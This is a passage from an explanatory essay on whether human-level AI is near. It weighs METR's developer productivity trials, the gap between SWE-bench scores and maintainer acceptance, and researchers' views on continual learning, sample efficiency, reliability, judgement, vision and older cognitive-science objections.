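Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held some tasks back. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Holding back such tasks can hide the time AI saves. If a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time on three and make no difference to the others, AI would save 15% of the total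 time. But if the developer keeps those three out of the experiment, it will show no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the task had taken. METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true benefit of AI.

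Some of this bias affected the original trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The developer also left out large open-ended projects because they were hard to describe neatly, even though AI might have helped more with those. So we can't assume the missing tasks were the ones where AI is weakest.

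Reanalysis can only partly correct the follow-up, because nobody can recover the times for tasks that developers never submitted. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* found speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the context, compared with about 6% overall. An estimate designed to favour large benefits came to 20%.

In the spring, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more value they produced, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR had expected a difference like this, because people use AI for things that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but doesn't matter much to the project.

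The respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the months when METR's trial measured a slowdown. Both results could be right, because the survey and the trial covered different people doing different work. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven respondents who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the change. AI probably did speed up technical work by early 2026, but we can't tell from these studies whether the gain was 10% or 100%.

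### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

Software is unusually easy to score, so it should offer the strongest evidence that test results carry over to real work. SWE-bench Verified tests AI on real problems from open-source projects, using a program to check whether it has solved them. In the projects themselves, experienced developers called maintainers decide which changes to accept. METR (2026) published a comparison of the two standards in March.

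Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions and 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier. METR didn't tell them which were which. They approved only 68% of the human solutions, which shows how much these decisions vary. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would score 50%.

Even with this allowance, the models' acceptance scores averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed. Some were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke existing code or didn't solve the problem. METR doesn't regard this as a fixed limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise after a review. The study also included no model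 newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI notes that a test written to check one particular change may reject a different solution that works just as well. In a small sample, METR found this in 1 of 27 problems, so leniency was the bigger error here.

A trend forecast depends most on whether the gap between the two standards is growing, since a constant gap would only push back the forecast date. Acceptance scores rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. But when METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. The study therefore gives little reason to discount the growth in AI's test scores, though it gives good reason to discount their level.

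### "Do you have a real job?"

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an essay predicting superintelligence, or AI far better than people at everything, by 2030. A reader named Jim asked whether Patel had "a real job" that involved using AI every day. Jim had such a job, and wrote that "this is not what I am seeing at all".

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replied that he did use AI every day, but he agreed with much of the objection. He had been arguing for a year and a half that AI is less productive because it lacks basic learning abilities. He thought it totally wrong to conclude that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He said it could solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, but couldn't edit his videos.

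Patel's forecast depends on AI research being unusual in that many of its results are easy to measure, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. AI could therefore become very good at AI research while remaining worse than people at most jobs. He expects such AI to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and to produce systems as generally capable as people.

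Unlike someone who extends a test score until it reaches human level, Patel needs success on measured tasks to predict success in only one job, AI research, rather than in jobs generally. So Jim's experience is weak evidence against Patel's forecast, unless Jim's job is a lot like AI research. It is better evidence against a forecaster who extends the time horizon to a working year and calls the result human-level AI.

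Patel still has to show that AI research is mostly work with measurable results. The studies of programmers are a reason for caution, because programming also has plenty of automatic tests, yet AI's scores on them overstated its usefulness.

### Narayanan's case against a sudden change

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist whose team studies how to evaluate AI agents, accepts that AI may transform the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. But in his July keynote at the machine learning conference ICML, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he argued that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will "suddenly put us all out of work" (Narayanan, 2026).

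Narayanan argues that an invention has to pass through several stages before it changes the economy. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, the language model is the invention and an AI code editor is a product built on it. People then have to start using the product, and later adapt their work to it. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), he and Sayash Kapoor point out that electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread, because firms had to train workers and reorganise, and laws had to change. They expect people to move to tasks that AI doesn't yet do. They also think some limits don't depend on how capable AI is. For example, AI can't fully replace a medical researcher if society doesn't let it run large medical experiments on people.

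Most of Narayanan's argument concerns AI's effects rather than its abilities, so he and a trend forecaster could both be right. But one part does concern ability. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he and Cotra discussed his idea that products such as travel-booking agents have to learn from failures under real conditions. Those failures take time to collect, and people may not want to be test subjects. If AI can only learn some kinds of work this way, slow adoption will also slow the growth of its abilities.

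The comparison with electricity is weaker for AI that could do a whole job. Factory owners had to reorganise their factories around electric motors because the motors couldn't do it for them. An AI that learned the way a new employee does could read the company's files, ask colleagues questions and find out why the billing broke. Narayanan and Kapoor are very sceptical of such "drop-in replacements" for workers. In 2025 they noted that AI systems couldn't gain new skills from experience without further training. Some of the delay they expect would therefore shrink if AI acquired this ability, but the delay caused by law and people's reluctance would remain.

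Narayanan also makes an exception for a future break in the pattern, such as AI that rapidly improves itself, though he isn't very worried about it. According to Stephanie Palazzolo's report for The Information, *AI Researchers Are Having an Identity Crisis*, he told the conference that AI lacks the creativity needed for major breakthroughs in AI research. That claim is about what AI can do, so it can't be settled by the history of electricity.

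### Missing ability or slow adoption?

People were already using AI heavily in 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was writing about 4% of the code changes on GitHub, the main code-sharing site, according to METR's February report. By the spring, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of roughly $60 billion a year. That is a lot for such a young technology, but modest for one that could do most office work. Revenue can't show whether this is because AI still lacks abilities or because firms are slow to use the ones it has, since customers will pay for a tool that helps with a few tasks in either case.

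We can learn more from cases where adoption isn't a barrier. The developers in METR's first trial used AI on about five-sixths of the recorded tasks where they could, so reluctance doesn't explain why it failed to speed them up. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) cited findings that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Better training for office staff won't help when AI attempts a project and the result isn't good enough. Epoch AI was also a willing user in Hong's trial of newer models on its own work, but none of the models met its standard.

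AI companies are also willing users, with early access to the best models. Epoch AI studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and looked for days on which one contributor produced more than an experienced developer could have written in 24 hours without AI. Such days were a small share of the total, but the share was growing. Epoch relied on AI models to estimate the hours, and a large amount of code isn't necessarily valuable. Still, if AI companies benefit greatly from the same models that help other software firms little, slow adoption better explains the difference.

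Another test is to follow a single model over several years. If firms keep getting more out of it for years after its release, they were slow to learn how to use it. If the benefits come quickly and then stop until a better model appears, the model's ability was the limit. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, gives the example that in 2025 fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users were using the reasoning models on a given day, although these were more capable than the ordinary ones. This seems to show slow adoption, but many people may have had no questions that needed the reasoning models.

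Researchers could also give AI what a new employee gets, such as access to old messages, a chance to ask questions and comments on a first draft. METR expects that better instructions would deal with many of the maintainers' complaints. If AI then did as well as people, its earlier failures would mostly reflect how researchers had set it up. But if it needed the same correction again the following week, it would lack the ability to learn from corrections.

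Unreliable AI is easy to mistake for slow adoption. A company may refuse to let AI send invoices because it gets one in fifty wrong, and a survey would record only that the company doesn't use AI for invoicing. It is more useful to ask its managers what would make them stop checking the invoices. If they want fewer mistakes, AI still lacks an ability the job requires, which isn't the case if they are waiting for a change in the law.

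METR's two experiments suggest that adoption can be quick once a tool is useful enough. In early 2025 AI slowed experienced developers down, and within about a year many of them didn't want to work without it. But open-source developers can choose their own tools, whereas a programmer at a hospital still has to persuade the head of billing to accept a new one.

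## Difficulties that AI researchers report

Researchers who doubt that human-level AI is near often begin with AI's inability to remember what it learns on the job. A hospital's programmer may remember which change broke the billing system two years ago, but an AI agent in the same job would know about it only if someone had written it down and the agent happened to read the note. These researchers also say that AI needs too many examples to learn anything new, makes too many mistakes over long tasks, has poor judgement where feedback is slow, and is bad at seeing and handling physical things. A few of the best known think the whole approach is wrong.

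### Continual learning

A language model's abilities are in its weights, numbers that change during training but stay fixed while people use the model. The model can also draw on its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. If a user corrects a draft, the next draft improves because the correction is in the window. Once the session ends, or the software replaces a full window with a summary, the model loses most of what it picked up.

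Patel wrote *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) after spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast. He rated them 5 out of 10 at jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips to post. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first four paragraphs were bad, and he rewrote them. Its suggestions then became good, but his preferences didn't carry over to the next session. Summaries of earlier work didn't solve the problem. Claude Code would undo an improvement he had worked out with it because the summary left out the reason for the change. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes about the mistake.

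Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even with more data on those jobs. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts by email. He gave the same odds that by 2032 AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

In a reply below the essay, a contributor to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, agreed with most of it but expected human-like learning by the end of 2028, because automated research would bring it forward. In another reply, Greenblatt thought that the gap between AI and people was one of degree. People on the job notice when something goes well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning could do the same for AI. It works less well for AI because AI is worse at judging its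 own work and learns less from each attempt, but both were improving. He also doubted that a lack of learning on the job was the main thing holding AI back, because the agents of mid-2025 couldn't match a programmer who had three hours, which is too little time to learn much about a job.

*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* reproduces a further argument by Patel. AI companies were paying for practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He said this would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills by themselves on the job. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a company that expected to solve continual learning in two years would still want to sell a model that could use Excel now.

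He also expected progress to be gradual. He wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that companies would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, but that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. Less than a year later, he forecast superintelligence by 2030.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's self-driving research, made a similar complaint in an October 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. The software developer Willison (2025) highlighted Karpathy's standard, that an agent should be like an employee or intern you would hire. Karpathy said agents fell short because they couldn't remember what you told them, weren't good enough with images and couldn't use a computer properly.

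The interview became famous for Karpathy's prediction that AGI was at least a decade away, as Fortune (2025) reported it. His own words, quoted in *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025), were less definite. He called the problems surmountable but difficult, and said that "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me". He based this on about 15 years of seeing how predictions in the field turned out. His list of failures is first-hand evidence of what agents couldn't do, but his estimate of a decade comes from a general impression of how long things take, so someone could accept the whole list and still expect a different date.

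Karpathy soon clarified that ten years should sound optimistic. Then in February 2026 he wrote on X that coding agents had basically started working in December. He was talking about programming, so he wasn't retracting what he had said about an employee who remembers things. But programming was one of the jobs he had in mind, and it changed within about two months of the interview.

Companies have found ways to work around AI's inability to learn from month to month. Context windows are longer, and agents keep notes in files that they reread later. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. So AI can do quite long pieces of work without this kind of learning, though a human intern would be noticeably better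 at the job by the end of the summer.

AI still doesn't learn on the job as people do, so the first of the three claims in an obstacle report is well supported here. Whether human-level AI requires this ability depends on the job, but a test that covers nearly every office job surely includes some where it matters, such as editing Patel's videos. The weakest claim is that AI will continue to lack this ability. In 2025 Patel's main reason for believing this was that he saw no obvious way to add continual learning to current models, and he admitted that seven years was a long time in AI.

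### Learning from few examples

Some researchers consider sample efficiency, or how few examples a model needs to learn something, a deeper problem than continual learning. Even a model that could update its weights every night would be hard to work with if it needed a thousand corrections to learn what a person learns from three. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

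Part of the reason is how reinforcement learning works. A model attempts a problem, and if its final answer is right, training makes it more likely to repeat everything it did along the way, including wrong turns it recovered from. A person would look back and work out which step had helped, but training needs many attempts to distinguish useful steps from useless ones. This is why Karpathy called reinforcement learning terrible, though he thought the alternatives were worse. Longer tasks make the process slower, because a model has to work for two hours on a two-hour task to produce a single success or failure to train on.

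A calculation in Greenblatt's reply to Patel shows how much less efficiently models must learn than people do. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, and expected companies to be training models with 10^27 before long, which is more than 3,000 times as many. If models learned as much from each operation as people do, they would already be vastly better than people at everything, and they aren't.

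By the same calculation, the gap in learning efficiency might not matter. Models have become better than most people at mathematics and programming, despite learning very inefficiently, because companies could afford to give them thousands of times more practice than a person gets. Whatever a model learns is available to all its copies, so it can be worth spending a lot of money to teach it something once. Greenblatt expected AI to automate AI research completely before it matched the best people at learning on the job.

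The best-known tests of this ability are the ARC-AGI puzzles, which François Chollet introduced in 2019 while working at Google. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how many skills it already has. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle uses a different rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

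When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, the best models scored below 10%. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85%. A month later the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with small video games that have no instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many moves this takes compared with a person. People could solve all the games, but the leading models of March 2026 scored below 1%. Those models are much older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the launch scores are weak evidence of what AI can do in December.

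People draw opposite lessons from this history. A trend forecaster can point out that ARC-AGI-2 also looked hopeless for AI when it was new, and that AI systems beat it in about a year. Chollet can answer that companies got there by practising on huge numbers of similar puzzles, and that needing so much practice is the inefficiency he set out to measure. Results on WeirdML V2, a test made of unusual machine learning problems, give him some support. Epoch AI found that progress on it had not accelerated, and suggested that this was because companies hadn't been training models for that kind of setup. If the models generalised well, progress should have accelerated anyway. But Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate change.

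AI clearly lacks human sample efficiency, and there is no sign that it will get it soon. The claim that human-level AI requires it is weak. Extra practice is a good substitute when a skill is common enough for a company to collect or generate thousands of examples, as with tax returns or Python programs. It doesn't help with skills specific to a single system, such as using a particular hospital's billing system.

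### Reliability over many steps

When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, it observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that agents seemed to have the knowledge for most single steps but struggled more to string them together. Compounding errors would explain this. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 99% per step, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps.

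| Uncorrected mistakes per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 61% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta, argued in 2023 that language models were doomed. They write one token at a time, and each token is another chance to go wrong, so he reasoned that a long answer should almost never be correct. Models have since written long proofs that pass a computer check. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

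LeCun's argument assumed that mistakes are permanent. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a permanent mistake, and its chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. A programmer's agent can notice and repair its mistakes because the program crashes or a test fails. An agent that misreads a client's wishes on step 12 may get no sign of it until the client sees the result. Checking its own work won't always help, since the misunderstanding that caused the mistake can also make the result look right to the agent.

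METR's data suggest that random slips are only part of the problem. If every step carried the same risk of failure, an AI's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, would be about a third of its 50% horizon (log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5 ≈ 0.32). GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes, which would give an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. METR measured 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) notes in *tdko's Shortform*. GPT-5 probably failed at some tasks every time, which would mean that it lacked more than consistency.

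For many jobs, even an 80% success rate is too low. METR's fitted curve can also give a horizon at 99%, though it is less reliable so far from the middle. For Claude Mythos Preview, the curve implies a 99% horizon of between three and four minutes. Raising that to 17.4 hours, the model's 50% horizon, would take about eight doublings, or two and a half years at the recent rate.

Karpathy compared building reliable AI agents to his work on self-driving at Tesla, where he said each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, took about the same amount of work as the last. This fits a trend forecast quite well, though people usually quote it as a reason for pessimism. Each extra nine makes an agent's mistakes ten times rarer, so it can handle about ten times as many steps. If each nine takes the same time, the length of the tasks it can complete grows exponentially.

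Kelly and colleagues at Google tested how reliably models answer questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, or what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is. The exam has 544 questions, grouped into families of one original and three close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% on a stricter score, which counts a family only if the model answers consistently across repeated tries and all the variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this score, at 92.4%.

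These five models all solved every family at least once in a few tries, so they had the abilities but used them inconsistently. In general, AI fails at easy questions less often than it does on this exam, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries and reviewers found the failure absurd. The models also had no tools, and one that could zoom in on the neon sign or run a program might catch some of its mistakes.

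Results on real work are more uneven. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how its agents handled research tasks from its own staff. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed, without help, 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. The agents may have failed because the code is hard, or because it depends on knowledge of OpenAI's systems that they didn't have. A lack of feedback probably doesn't explain the failures, since engineers can usually run such code and see whether it works.

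Human-level AI plainly needs to be reliable, and current systems' failures are easy to demonstrate. The case that these failures will last is much weaker, because the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with 80% reliability has been growing about as fast as the length they can complete with 50% reliability. A stronger sceptical argument is that most jobs need 99% reliability or more, which would delay human-level AI by a few years if the trend continued.

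### Judgement without quick feedback

A model's answer to a mathematics problem can be checked within seconds. A research director who chooses between two projects may wait a year to learn how the chosen one turned out, and will never learn what would have happened with the other. Reinforcement learning needs many clear results, and decisions like this produce very few. People also get few results, but they can learn something from a few dozen projects over a career. AI's poor judgement may therefore result partly from its poor sample efficiency.

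In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tested this with tasks that matter for automating AI research but that no program can score. In one, models had to design new tests of AI capability. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

The models are improving, however. METR rated the designs of Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models "borderline above the bar", and those of models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". No design was useful to METR's staff, so the bar must be lower than that. A change between two verbal ratings is also hard to extrapolate, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

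*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how often an AI model agrees with experienced researchers about which of two research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and the researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and could then change their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which people felt confident about which was better. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

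With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on Fable's score is about 10 percentage points either way, so the model may have done little better than guessing. The gap between Fable and the researchers is too large to be luck. But the test measures agreement with a particular group of people, and nobody knows yet which proposals would have led to good research. A model with better judgement than the researchers would also score lower for disagreeing with them.

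AI companies still leave research decisions to people. At OpenAI, people set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to its September report. This could be because AI has poor judgement, but a company might also keep people in charge for safety, or because managers like making the decisions.

Companies have ways to train a model's judgement without waiting years for results. They can train it to predict what experts would prefer, although that mostly teaches it to copy their opinions, including their mistakes. They can also have it predict the results of small experiments that finish quickly. This gives clear feedback, but a model that is good at choosing between two afternoon experiments may not be good at choosing what a laboratory should work on for the next two years.

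Judgement is the most serious of the five difficulties. The two tests found it missing in recent models, and a person who couldn't tell good work from bad would not last long in most professional jobs. The weakest claim is again that the problem will last, but there is less evidence against this claim for judgement than for reliability. Forecasters can chart several years of decline in mistakes, but for judgement they have only one improvement in METR's ratings. Judgement is also hard to measure, so companies have little to train models against.

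### Vision and physical skill

The neon sign question is about vision, as are most of the questions that the best models still get wrong. Kelly and colleagues found that visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with these questions than with text. That would make sense if the model makes the mistake when it first processes the image, because more reasoning may not reveal that it misread the colour of a letter, for example.

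Poor vision also makes it harder for AI to use a computer the way office workers do, by looking at the screen and clicking. In his 2025 essay, Patel argued that computer use would improve slowly because nobody had collected recordings of people using software on the scale of the internet's text. He thought computer use was at about the stage language models had reached with GPT-2, four years before GPT-4. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him that reliable agents would arrive by the end of 2026, and that people could then tell an AI to do their taxes.

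An office agent can often work without using the screen, because many programs accept commands directly from other software. An agent that writes good code can send those commands instead of clicking. This doesn't work for programs that don't accept such commands, or for jobs where the work itself is visual, such as video editing.

Robots have an even greater shortage of data, because text and video don't record how hard a hand presses or when an object starts to slip. They also have to react within a fraction of a second, and some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone. Researchers have made some progress in reducing the amount of robot data needed. Meta's 2025 model V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's team trained on more than a million hours of internet video, needed only about 62 hours of robot recordings to control a robot arm in laboratories it hadn't seen. The arm picked objects up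 and put them down, which is much simpler than repairing a sink.

Several tests of human-level AI leave out physical work, so the weakest claim here is usually that physical skill is needed. Poor vision matters more, because office workers look at screens all day, but the best models' single-try scores suggest that the problem is now occasional errors. A test that includes every occupation clearly does require physical skill. It is then uncertain how long AI will take to acquire it, and none of the software trends measure that.

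### Is the present approach wrong?

LeCun, Chollet and Richard Sutton think these difficulties have a common cause, which is that language models learn in the wrong way. They therefore don't expect training larger models on more data to fix the difficulties.

Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award for it, told Patel in September 2025 that a language model learns what a person would say next, not what will happen next. He said that because the model has no goal in the world, no outcome can show it to be wrong, and it can't learn from being surprised. An animal, by contrast, learns from the results of its actions all its life. Sutton thought that a system built to learn this way would need no separate training phase and would make today's models obsolete.

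Karpathy answered part of this in an interview with Patel a few weeks later. He pointed out that animals don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution has already supplied most of the ability, and he described pretraining as a crude but practical substitute for evolution. Sutton's description also fits pretraining better than it fits the training that follows. A model that is trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning does have a goal, and it receives feedback when it fails.

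Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten have argued about whether that is enough. One wrote that language models have for some time learned by means other than imitation, and suspected that cost and convenience now held back continual learning more than any technical limit did. Another replied that reinforcement learning can't turn an imitator into a continual learner, because a continual learner has to be trained as one from the start. Neither has backed their claim with an experiment. To support the second claim, someone would have to show that models that start from imitation stop getting better at learning on the job, while models built differently keep improving.

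LeCun objects that text contains too little of what people know about the physical world. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to build what he calls world models. V-JEPA 2, an early example, learns from video by predicting a compressed description of the hidden parts instead of every pixel. A robot can then use the model to predict the results of several actions and choose the best action. If LeCun is right, language models should be worst at the things Kelly and colleagues found them bad at. But his theory also led him to expect that they would fail at long chains of reasoning, and they have become very good at those in mathematics.

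Chollet's view has changed more. He used to argue that language models mostly retrieve and recombine memorised patterns. When OpenAI's o3 did well on the first ARC-AGI test in December 2024, he called it a genuine advance because the model searched for a solution to each new puzzle. He still thinks this kind of search wastes an enormous amount of computation, and his company, Ndea, is trying to combine neural networks with programs the system writes itself. Yet he has also talked about AGI arriving around 2030, earlier than Karpathy's estimate of a decade.

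A researcher can therefore believe that language models are the wrong approach and still expect human-level AI soon. That belief supports a late date only if companies are also slow to find or adopt a better approach. Companies do change methods, as they did with the reasoning models that impressed Chollet. OpenAI released the first of these about two years after GPT-4. The change Sutton wants might take much longer, because companies would have to give up the pretraining that every leading model depends on.

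## Objections from the study of the mind

LeCun, Chollet and Sutton object to how today's models learn. Other sceptics start from the human mind and ask what researchers would have to know about it, or build into a machine, to match it. Some of their arguments are older than language models, so later events have already tested parts of them.

### Does AI need a theory of the brain?

In October 2011, Paul Allen, who had co-founded Microsoft and founded a brain research institute, and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT Technology Review. They disputed the forecasts of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who extrapolated from the exponential growth of computing. Kurzweil expected the singularity, when machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence, by 2045.

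A summary from a group that studies AI forecasts, AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), breaks the argument into premises:

1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. To get the software, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists are unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045.
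4. Copying a brain by 2045 is unlikely, because even a good scan is no use without knowing how the scanned parts behave.
5. Building an equivalent from scratch by 2045 is unlikely, because AI research is far from doing so and isn't speeding up.

Allen and Greaves expected slow progress because of what they called the complexity brake, meaning that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. They contrast computer memory, which has billions of identical transistors, with the brain, where evolution has refined every circuit separately, in a passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*. An extract in *Existential risk from AI*, a set of reading notes, is blunter than the summary by AI Impacts: "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software".

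Kurzweil (2011) replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen didn't seem to have read the book whose title he was mocking. His main answer to the complexity brake was that the human genome, once compressed, holds only about 50 million bytes of information, and only part of that describes the brain. So the brain's initial design can't contain trillions of separate details, and it must repeat the same patterns many times.

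This limits how long a description of the design has to be, but not how long it takes to find one, just as the code for a combination lock is short but can take a long time to guess. Still, language models fit Kurzweil's picture rather well, because the program that defines one is short and nearly all the complexity is in the weights, which come from training.

Another reply that month challenged the premise. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that people can simulate a system they don't understand if they can scan it. He was right that understanding wasn't necessary, but scanning is not how researchers have managed without it. In 2024 scientists published a wiring map of a fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

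Language models undermined the premise about building from scratch. Their developers had no theory of how the brain produces language and instead trained a general-purpose network on a great deal of text. Models that started this way now write long proofs and large programs. Allen and Greaves could still be right about 2045, but the state of AI research no longer supports their prediction.

Their premises about neuroscience have held up much better. Nobody has a detailed scientific account of human thought, and the complexity brake may explain why. It even seems to apply to language models, since researchers understand only parts of what goes on inside them, but companies have still been able to train better ones.

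In 2015, AI Impacts pointed out a different weakness in Allen and Greaves's argument. They had said that science had far to go and was moving slowly, but nobody could tell whether it would get there by 2045 without measuring both the distance and the speed. AI Impacts also noted that people with at least as much expertise disagreed with them. Researchers have since developed measures of the speed of AI progress, such as the time horizon, but the remaining distance is still a matter of judgement.

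The other side also made mistakes. Allen's example of something AI couldn't do was inferring that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. A commenter in the forum thread *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* suspected that by the time AI could do this, human-level AI would probably not be far off. Language models have drawn inferences like that since about 2020, and people still disagree about whether human-level AI is one year away or thirty. Both Allen and the commenter treated a piece of common sense as a sign of general ability, but AI acquired it long before the rest of that ability.

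### The missing ingredients

By 2017 neural networks could recognise images and play video games, so sceptics could make more specific objections. In "Building machines that learn and think like people", published in Behavioral and Brain Sciences, the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued that people learn fast because of a few abilities that machines lacked. They wanted machines to have these abilities, but didn't ask engineers to copy the brain. The abilities include an infant's grasp of how objects move and what other people want, as well as explaining events by their causes, building new ideas out of old parts and getting better at learning itself.

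One of their examples was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind had compared its game-playing network with a professional player who practised each game for about two hours. The network had the equivalent of 924 hours of play, but its Frostbite score was still less than a tenth of the player's. A person who knows the game can immediately switch to a new goal, such as finishing as close as possible to 300 points, while the network would have needed retraining.

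In January 2018 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, published a list of ten limits of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He concluded that reaching human-level AI would require other techniques alongside deep learning, and he particularly wanted symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and variables.

The two lists overlap, and together they make 13 items:

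| Ability or limit | Named by | Systems of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Building complex things from parts | Both | Largely overcome |
| Open-ended inference from a text | Marcus | Largely overcome |
| Using prior knowledge | Marcus | Largely overcome |
| Using rich knowledge quickly | Lake and colleagues | Largely overcome for text |
| Intuitive physics | Lake and colleagues | Partly: better in words than with objects |
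| Intuitive psychology | Lake and colleagues | Partly: good in conversation, hard to test |
| Telling causes from correlations | Both | Partly |
| Learning to learn, and transfer | Both | Partly: weak in unfamiliar settings |
| Coping with a changing world | Marcus | Partly: can look things up, but weights stay fixed |
| Trustworthy answers | Marcus | Partly: high accuracy, less consistency |
| Ease of engineering | Marcus | Partly: widely used, hard to guarantee |
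| Learning from little data | Both | Still missing |
| Transparency | Marcus | Still missing |

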